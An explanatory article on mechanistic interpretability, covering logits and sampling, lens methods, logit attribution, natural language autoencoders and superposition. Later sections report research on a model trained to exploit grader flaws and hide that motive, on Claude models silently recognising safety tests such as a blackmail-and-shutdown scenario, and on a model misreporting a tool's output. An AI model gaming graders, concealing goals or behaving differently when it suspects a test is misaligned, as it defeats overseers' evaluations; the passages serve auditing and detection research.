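# Explaining a single language-model output from its activations: what a trace can and cannot show

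## What has to be explained when a model produces a string?

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes, for each token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *Tokens* are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Chatbots and coding agents write by repeatedly computing these probabilities, picking a token and appending it to the text. To compute the probabilities, the model first computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Anyone with a copy of the model can save and inspect them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's outputs from these numbers.

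People usually ask for an explanation after the fact, for example when a chatbot has stated something false or an agent has deleted a file. An explanation constructed after the output exists is *post-hoc*. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional division between models a person can follow directly, such as small decision trees, and deep neural networks, which need secondary methods to explain their outputs. An explanation is *mechanistic* when it accounts for the output through the model's internal parts and the way their outputs combine. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The scope of the term "mechanistic" is disputed. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based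 Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) notes that older research also studied the insides of models. It adopts a broad definition that covers any work describing a model's internals, which is a much lower standard than recovering readable source code.

### One pass through the model

Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A tokenizer, a small separate program, cuts it into tokens and replaces each with an identifying number. The model holds a learned table with one row per vocabulary entry and copies out the matching row for each token. This row is the token's *embedding*, and it is the starting value of the *residual stream*: the running list of numbers at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. In the notation of Rai and colleagues, layer $l$ updates the stream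 at position $i$ by

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h$ is the stream, $a$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $f$ is the output of its feed-forward block.

Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. Each attention block contains many heads that run in parallel. At "in", the last position, where the model has to predict the next token, a head computes a list of numbers (the query) and compares it with a similar list (a key) at every position up to and including that one. The comparisons become weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of a third list (the value) from each position, and writes the result into the stream at "in". Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, while the values separately determine what information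 moves. Any information about the Colosseum that affects the prediction has to reach the last position through attention.

The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the *neurons*, and there are typically four for every entry in the stream. Many recent models divide this block into "experts" and run only a few of them for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 activates 16 of 896, according to its announcement (Kimi, 2026). A record of such a model's computation has to include which experts ran.

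Elhage and colleagues found a circuit in a toy model in which two attention heads work together to continue a name. In the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". At "urs", one head copies in the information that the preceding token was "D". At the second "D", a head in a later layer finds the position with this information and raises the score of its token, "urs". The model then continues the name correctly, which neither head could have done alone.

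Each block adds its output to the stream, so the final stream is the original embedding plus the sum of all the block outputs. An investigator can therefore ask how much each block's addition contributed to the final score. However, the model also rescales the stream before reading from it, a step that simplified accounts leave out. The effect of one addition therefore depends partly on the size of all the others.

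Some of the largest open models of 2026 no longer use a plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps several parallel copies of the stream and mixes them between layers, using a matrix with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one. Kimi K3 uses "attention residuals", in which a layer's input is a weighted mixture of earlier outputs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) contrasts this design, which learns which earlier outputs to draw on, with the standard stream, which adds them all equally. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports another model with the same design, which computes new weights for each token. In all of these models, the final state is still a sum of block outputs, but each output now has a multiplier that depends on the text, so a block's raw output alone is a misleading measure of its contribution.

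After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding, and gets a score for every vocabulary entry. These scores are the *logits*. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

### What the draw contributes

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which give probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. A random-number generator then draws a token according to these probabilities. Suppose it draws the second token.

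The activations explain why the second token had a 26% chance of being chosen. A random draw, made outside the network after the last activation, then selected it. The layers contain no reason why the model "preferred" the second token, because the model gave the first token a higher score.

Settings outside the network also affect which token is chosen. The software divides the logits by the temperature before it applies softmax, so a low temperature favours the leading token. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest logit instead of sampling. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. Those settings lower the second token's probability in the example from 26% to 19% and exclude the third token. Moonshot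 tested Kimi K3 with both settings at 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The network produces the same logits under either pair of settings, so an investigator needs to know the settings as well as the text.

### A string is many passes

An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such steps, each with its own logits and its own draw. The probability of the whole string is the product of the conditional probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

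$$\log P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If three tokens in a row have conditional probabilities of 0.26, 0.90 and 0.95, the natural logs of those probabilities are −1.35, −0.11 and −0.05, and the string has a probability of about 22%. The first token accounts for nearly all of the improbability, because the other two were likely once it was in the text.

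Real answers can depend on a single token in the same way. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by an AI company, reports that an open model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words that introduce Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different texts. To explain why one of the eight differs from the majority, an investigator has to start at token 103, because the model generated everything after "New York City" with those words already in its context.

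### Replaying a recorded text

To recover the activations behind a recorded answer, the investigator runs the model on the prompt and answer together, without sampling any tokens. Attention reaches only backwards, so the residual stream at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, and a single pass reproduces what the model computed while writing the answer. Saving a run's activations in this way is also an early step in the causal experiments described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024).

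The reproduction is exact except for rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on its order. (With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 becomes 1250.) Yuan and colleagues found that changing only the type and number of processors and the batch size (how many texts the machine handles at once) could alter the output even at temperature 0. In one run, the token "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts differed from that point on. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics test varied across setups with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed almost all the variation.

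Researchers disagree about the cause. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the order in which parallel threads do their work. Thinking Machines argue that a model's forward pass adds in the same order every time for a given batch, but that the batch changes with the number of other users on the server. Their evidence is strong. When they substituted arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 Feynman answers came out the same. DeepSeek built routines of this kind for both training and serving DeepSeek-V4.

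Rounding affects a replay less than a fresh run because the text is already fixed, so reversing a near-tie at one position cannot change the rest of the answer. But rounding still limits what a replay can explain. In the Feynman case, the split of 992 to 8 is not a probability that the model assigned, since nothing was sampled at temperature 0. The activations can show why two continuations scored almost equally, but only the last digits of the arithmetic decided between them.

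Replaying requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. Some developers publish them. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* dates the release of the weights to July 27, 2026 for Kimi K3 and November 4 for its successor K3.1 Pro. Anyone may download and inspect these weights, but in practice only those with the hardware can. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model has 284 billion parameters and is more realistic for a university group to study. With a closed model, only the developer and those it gives access to can do the replay, while everyone else can only send prompts and count how often each answer comes back.

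Even with full access, the record is unwieldy. A model with 50 layers and a stream 10,000 entries wide would have two million neuron activations per token, or a billion for an answer of 500 tokens. One could recompute every logit from this record, but it does not show which numbers mattered or what any of them stood for. Looking at the stream entry by entry is not much help either, because a single entry need not have a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. An explanation has to leave out nearly all of the record, and what it can leave out depends on the question.

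### Why this token rather than that one?

"Why did the model write 'barking'?" is a poor question because the answer depends on which alternative word you have in mind. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from". Standard methods for scoring the influence of each input word usually pick out the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why the next one is a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" end that way too. When Yin and Neubig asked why GPT-2 predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the influential word was "dog". When they asked why it predicted "barking" instead of "walking", the influential word was "stop". The prompt, output and activations were the same both times, and only the alternative changed.

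They call the produced token the target and the alternative the foil. One of their methods erases an input word and measures how much the target's score falls relative to the foil's. They tested such methods on pairs of sentences where grammar dictates which earlier word should matter. For example, "teenagers" should favour "themselves" over "herself". Contrastive scores matched the expected word better overall in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, while ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. These models are small by current standards, and matching the grammar does not prove that the model used the word. The argument for naming a foil does not depend on these results, because a single token settles grammar, topic and tone at once, and an explanation that does not specify which of these it addresses will mix them up.

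The usual measure for such a contrast is the *logit difference*: the score of the token produced minus the score of a chosen alternative. A single logit means little, because adding 100 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits does have a fixed meaning. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a paper on how models count characters, includes the short derivation: the denominator of the softmax is the same for both tokens, so it cancels, and

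$$\ell_a - \ell_b = \log P(a) - \log P(b).$$

In the three-token example, the second token's logit difference is +2 against the third token and −1 against the first. The activations can therefore explain why the model produced the second token rather than the third, but not why it produced the second rather than the first, which scored higher. One can still ask why the first token led by only 1, which left the second a real chance of being sampled.

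The investigator has to choose the alternative, and should do so before experimenting. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) fixes the correct answer and its highest-scoring rival before changing anything inside the model. Otherwise, another answer could become the highest-scoring rival partway through, and the measurement would jump for that reason alone. The paper treats the choice of score as part of the explanation under test, which seems right because a different rival can reveal different causes, as "dog" and "stop" did.

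A logit difference also ignores every token outside the pair. If the third logit in the example rises from 0 to 10, the first two still differ by 1, but the third token now has 99.9% of the probability. For cases like this, *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports the difference in probability, which here shrinks from about 0.45 to almost 0. Sometimes the natural contrast is between groups of tokens. When a sentence gives the year a war began and the model has to supply the year it ended, *Beyond Patching* adds up the probability of all the later years and subtracts that of the rest.

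A practical way to explain why a model produced one string rather than another is to find the first token where they differ and ask why the model produced that token instead of the alternative. After that point, the two strings have different contexts, so comparing later tokens no longer holds the rest of the text constant.

To answer "Where did it go wrong?", we have to identify the token, layer or component at which the computation departed from one that would have given an acceptable output. Someone who knows that location exactly may still be unable to answer "Why did the model produce it?", which requires explaining what made that output more likely than a stated alternative.

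## What can be read from the activations at each layer?

To find where a computation departed from an acceptable one, an investigator has to know what information the residual stream held at each layer. A person can't read that directly from a list of ten thousand numbers, so the methods in this section translate the list into scores over words, shares of a logit difference, or whole sentences. They all work on saved activations and don't change the model's run.

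### Words at every layer

The oldest of these methods is the *logit lens*, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist published in 2020. It applies the model's last two steps, the rescaling (the final normalisation) and the unembedding, to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{logit lens}(h^{l}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{l})\big)$$

Here $h^l$ is the stream at one position after layer $l$, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a ranked list of tokens for every layer and position. The method requires very little computation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a system that runs it on ten prompts and gives the output to an AI agent as a starting point for working out how a model does a task.

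The logit lens works as well as it does because each block only adds to the residual stream, so a pattern that will raise the logit for "Rome" at the end may already be present halfway up. But early layers don't necessarily use the format that the unembedding can decode. On one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out that the question was about Mars before it could answer "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but meaningless fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below about 58% of the model's depth.

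The *tuned lens* was an attempt to fix this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) treats each layer as a small update to a provisional prediction of the next token. It inserts a learned correction, a matrix $A_l$ and a bias $b_l$, before the unembedding step:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h^{l}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l h^{l} + b_l)\big)$$

Training adjusts the correction until the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The matrices are large because their size grows with the square of the stream's width. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) presents a compressed form with up to 98.4% fewer trained values.

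The tuned lens applies a correction that is trained to predict the model's final answer, so the correction learns to use whatever early hints of that answer are present. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, and "Mars" never ranked first. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the bias, which is the same for every text. An investigator who uses the tuned lens to find out what the stream held at layer 20 would therefore get a prediction of layer 50.

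### Measuring the correction instead of training it

These comparisons come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. Anthropic presented the work to general readers in *A global workspace in language models* (July 6, 2026).

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Suppose that raising the third entry of the stream at layer 20 by 0.01 raises the seventh entry of the final stream by 0.02. The table then has a 2 in its seventh row and third column. Gurnee and colleagues compute such tables for the effect of one position on itself and on every later position, and average them over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

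$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h^{l}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h^{l})\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ is the identity. The sensitivities on a single text reflect how the model is using a concept there. Averaging over many texts cancels out those particular uses and leaves the tendency of an activation to make the model say a given word, now or later.

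Much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", a model already looks up facts such as "basketball", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next token. A lens that counts effects on later tokens can detect it. According to the review, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current token scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

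The review also explains why sensitivities should work better than a trained correction. The correction is trained to predict what the final layer usually contains from the current stream, so it picks up everything the later layers compute. A Jacobian measures what would change if the stream shifted by a tiny amount, too small to trigger that computation.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens gave "spider" at intermediate layers of Sonnet 4.5, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 to the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The J-lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the model, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last layers, which is the order in which a person would calculate them.

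Gurnee and colleagues assembled six kinds of prompt with a known unspoken intermediate, and counted how often each lens ranked it among its top tokens at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six, though only narrowly better than the logit lens on some, and the tuned lens came last. The test is generous because a hit at any one layer counts as a success, and all the intermediates were single tokens. The J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, which is reasonable when the goal is to explain an intermediate step.

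*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Both are tiny models from 2019, whereas Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and state that they do not know how their findings vary with size. The choice of score also matters, because any test based on next-token prediction would favour the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5 as well. Even so, the failed replication is a reason to check that the J-lens works on a new model before relying on it.

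In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens outputs mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether those layers hold nothing that could be put into words or the lens fails to read what they hold. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a variant that gives far fewer incoherent tokens there and sometimes finds concepts the J-lens misses, which suggests that at least part of the noise comes from the lens. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* calls the lens "useful (but limited)", mainly for generating hypotheses. A reader of that review tested whether the J-lens could detect a model silently following a hint. It scored 0.746 on held-out data, against 0.690 for a baseline that used only the words in the transcript, and the difference was smaller than the margin set in advance.

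### Concepts longer than one token

All three lenses score single tokens. In a safety test where the model considered blackmail, the J-lens gave "black" and "ext", the first pieces of "blackmail" and "extortion". Someone who did not already know the story might not understand what these tokens referred to.

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the *template lens*, or T-lens, in an appendix to correct this. They took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each, ending just before the word would naturally appear. They ran the model on the passages and averaged the activations at the last position, which gives a mean activation $\mu_w$ for each word $w$. The template is

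$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over all the passages, $\Sigma$ describes how the entries of the stream vary together, and $\lambda$ is a small stabilising constant. Subtracting $\mu$ removes what all the contexts share. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ discounts directions in which activations vary a great deal anyway. To read an activation, one measures how far it points along each template. There is a theoretical link to the J-lens: if activations followed a normal distribution, and the chance of saying $w$ depended on nothing else, the template would be proportional to the average sensitivity of that chance to the activation. Neither condition holds exactly.

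In the blackmail test, the template lens returned "blackmail" as a whole word. On 126 prompts whose intermediates were one to four tokens long, its success rate stayed roughly constant as length increased, while the J-lens's fell sharply. But the template lens brings back the tuned lens's tendency to skip to the answer in early layers. A few words also rank at the top for many unrelated texts, and the authors delete them from the word list. The list has to exist beforehand, so an investigator can find only concepts that somebody thought to include.

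*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, which avoids the fixed list. It takes first-token clues, such as "black", from an existing lens and asks the model to complete them using the prompt as context. It then scores each candidate, such as "black hole", by comparing the original activation with one derived from a text containing the phrase. Over 2,400 prompts and five open models, the right concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of prompts with clues from the J-lens and 54.5% with clues from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Scoring rarely caused the failures, since the right answer reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and lens, when the researchers added it to the candidates by hand.

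In one of their examples, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two similar puzzles, one consistent and one containing a contradiction. The Concept Lens found "youngest person" on the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" on the other. The activations differed in a way that a reader of the transcript could not have seen.

### Dividing a logit difference among components

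A lens gives the state of the stream after a layer, but it does not show which block put a word there. *Direct logit attribution* does this for the final prediction. Because the final stream is a sum, a logit difference splits into one term per addition. If $c$ runs over the embedding and the block outputs at the last position, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the token produced and its alternative, then

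$$\ell_a - \ell_b = \sum_c \frac{(u_a - u_b)\cdot \Gamma c}{r}$$

The normalisation divides the stream by its overall size $r$ and multiplies each entry by a learned constant, collected in $\Gamma$. The value of $r$ depends on the whole stream, so the split only works if one holds $r$ fixed at the value it had in the actual run. Each term is then one component's direct contribution. (In the newer designs that weight earlier outputs, each term also needs its weight.)

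Suppose a model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and we compare it with "Paris". Four components make a difference. In order of depth, an attention head contributes +1.2, a feed-forward block +0.6, a second head −0.4 and a last feed-forward block +0.1.

$$1.2 + 0.6 - 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5$$

A logit difference of 1.5 makes "Rome" about 4.5 times as probable as "Paris". The second head reduced this difference, and without its term the ratio would be about 6.7. A component that raised both cities' logits by 3 would contribute zero to the difference.

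The running totals are 1.2, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.5. The logit lens would show these values after each component, apart from its rescaling at every layer. Here, the lens would dip between two layers because the second head's contribution is negative.

Removing the first head would not necessarily lower the total by 1.2, for two reasons. First, removing it changes $r$, and if $r$ fell by 10%, the remaining 0.3 would become 0.33. Second, and more seriously, the later blocks read the stream that the head wrote to, so they might produce something else without it. The three other terms describe what those blocks did with the head present.

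Direct attribution also credits only components that write to the position where the model makes its prediction. Suppose a feed-forward block at the "Colosseum" position looked up the city, and the first head carried it to the last position. The head would get the whole +1.2 and the block would get nothing. Because the head's output is a weighted sum over positions, one can split its term by source position. This would point back to "Colosseum", but it would not show how the information came to be there.

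### Putting an activation into sentences

A lens that returns "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three words relate. An older approach is to insert the activation into a prompt and have a model describe it. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) lists Patchscopes, from 2024, as an example. Gong and colleagues point out that the describing model can ignore the activation and fall back on familiar word associations.

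In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, added a check on the description. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives one activation, in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* receives only those paragraphs and has to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average squared error

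$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{AV}(h)}\big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

where $h$ is the activation scaled to length 1, $z$ the text, AV the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to a better reconstruction more likely.

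The authors measure quality by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. They first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text up to each activation, which gave about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. By comparison, the words in a J-lens readout never account for more than a tenth of an activation's variance. However, the training summaries were Claude's guesses at what a model reading the text would be "thinking about", and the authors accept that this introduces unknown biases.

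The training objective doesn't require the text to be true or readable. Two networks that develop a private code could reconstruct activations well from gibberish, and some early runs without the summaries degenerated into garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the meaning of the words.

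They also built five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for NLAs on three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model given only the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore show that training makes the explanations more informative, but not whether the explanations reveal anything that isn't already in the transcript.

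Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives better evidence on that point, from an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded it, and to conceal this. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, while those with other tools succeeded in less than 3%. The results also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the motive, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed individual habits but not what connected them.

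#### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The best-known NLA findings concern whether a model's activations represent that it is being tested when its output doesn't say so. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him. Its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

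To count such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if the explanation of any sampled token referred to a test. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, and in under 1% of ordinary chats with users. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's own text showed no awareness of being tested.

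These percentages come from an arbitrary rule, flagging on any of 50 sampled tokens, and are not probabilities that the model "believed" anything. On the blackmail test, the measure detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because the sample often missed the relevant sentences. The authors recommend using the measure only for comparisons. They checked that it changes as expected. It fell or stayed level when they rewrote eleven evaluations to look more realistic. It also rose when they added a direction in the activations associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted it.

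The second check, adding a direction, is stronger than rewriting the prompt. The verbaliser is itself a copy of Claude and can recognise a test. If an activation encoded only "an engineer, an affair, a shutdown", the verbaliser might infer from those details that the scenario was a test. Rewriting the prompt changes the details too, so the awareness measure would fall whether the suspicion arose in the model or in the verbaliser. Adding a direction leaves the prompt unchanged and shows that the verbaliser's text responds to something in the activations. Some of the 26% could still be the verbaliser's own inference.

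#### Invented details and independent checks

Some claims in NLA explanations are false. The explanation for a two-line poem about a rabbit and a carrot included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the poem. The explanation for a passage on Korean history included a historical source that the passage did not mention. Such errors are common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Removing a true claim also tends to damage the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

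All these rules of thumb come from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. It is unknown whether they hold for claims about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a hypothesis and look for other evidence to support it. In one test, they asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum using a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 as though the tool had returned it. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features raised or lowered the output, supported this. It showed that a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was still reading the question and that this feature outweighed the tool's result. The NLA's text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model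 gave the answer. The authors took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

In the rabbit poem, researchers edited the explanation to describe a mouse, rebuilt the activation from it, and used the difference to alter the run. The rhyme changed about half the time. The researchers also used NLAs to investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and found the likely cause in its training data.

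An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading one layer of a 500-token answer takes about 250,000 tokens. In practice, this much computation limits investigators to a few positions, and they may choose the wrong ones.

#### Asking a question instead

*Activation oracles*, which Karvonen and colleagues presented in December 2025, are models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as what language a text is in. Researchers train them on data from conversations where the answer is already known, for example because the assistant had instructions to discuss a particular topic. Researchers can ask an oracle directly about a property of interest, which an NLA's output may never include. But they can only train the oracle on questions whose answers they know, and must trust it to generalise to others.

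An oracle can also guess from the question. Asked whether the model represents the user as Russian, it could plausibly answer "yes" whatever the activation contains. An NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%, and one oracle confidently explained a response about electronic locks with an unrelated story about memorable brand names. These oracles had minimal training, and better-trained ones may do better.

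### Readable information that the model does not use

The methods here can all establish that an activation contains some information, but not that the model used it to produce the output. Even direct logit attribution, which measures how much a component added to the score, does not show which of the facts readable in the residual stream led the component to add it.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that never names its language, and asked it to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or detect whether the language switches partway through. The J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks. They then replaced the "Spanish" direction in the activations with the one for "French". The model now named the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage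 in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted it. The pattern held across eight passages.

The readable copy of "Spanish" in the activations made no difference to the Spanish continuation. The model must have represented the language in order to continue in it, but in a form that the lens did not pick up. Someone who had only read the activations would have found "Spanish" near the top of the lens's list and taken it for the reason the model continued in Spanish.

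The reverse also happens. When the model continued a text with fixed line lengths, it broke its lines at about the right column, but the J-lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same text. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that the model is not keeping track of something.

Being able to read information at one location also doesn't show that changing it there would affect the output most. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* reports on models that process images and text, and that had to identify a state or country on the way to an answer. The state or country could be read both at the name of a city and at the end of the prompt, but replacing it at the city's name redirected the answer more often. Pettyjohn and colleagues likewise found that the components where a behaviour is easiest to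 see are not always those where changing an activation has the most effect.

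## What does it mean that a neuron or feature fired?

A lens reads the whole residual stream at one position. To find out what went into the stream, researchers look at smaller units and report findings such as "the basketball feature fired on this token". "Fired" means that the unit's activation was above some threshold, which is a measurement. A person or another model chose the label "basketball" after looking at texts on which the unit was active, so the label is an interpretation.

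### Neurons in current models

In older models, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and applies a function that turns negative sums into zero or something close to it. Most current models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums and multiply them:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the rescaled stream at one position, and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two lists of learned weights. The first sum acts as a gate. If it is 2 and the second sum is −1.5, SiLU(2) is about 1.76 and the activation is about −2.64. If the first sum is −4 instead, SiLU(−4) is about −0.07 and the activation is about 0.1.

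The neuron multiplies a fixed list of weights, its output vector, by this activation and adds the result to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector (a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations) that the context switches on. A strongly negative activation adds the same vector with its sign reversed, so it can matter as much as a strongly positive one. Because a gated neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, whether the neuron "fired" depends on where the investigator sets the threshold.

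### More concepts than neurons

Many neurons don't appear to stand for a single thing, which makes them less convenient units for explaining an output. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. One neuron in the image-recognition model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

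The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so has to "smear" each concept across many neurons (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). Each neuron then helps represent many concepts.

Superposition is possible because a list of 10,000 numbers has room for only 10,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1%. If 100 other concepts of equal strength are present, their overlaps partly cancel and add up to about 10% of the signal, which a threshold can filter out. With 10,000 present, the noise would be as large as the signal. Superposition works only if few of the possible concepts are present at any one token.

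Polysemantic neurons can also exist without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the concepts have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. For example, two neurons might represent one concept as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts.

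### Splitting an activation into features

If superposition is right, the readable units are directions, and an investigator has to find them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that learns them from a large number of saved activations. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature activations $f$, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

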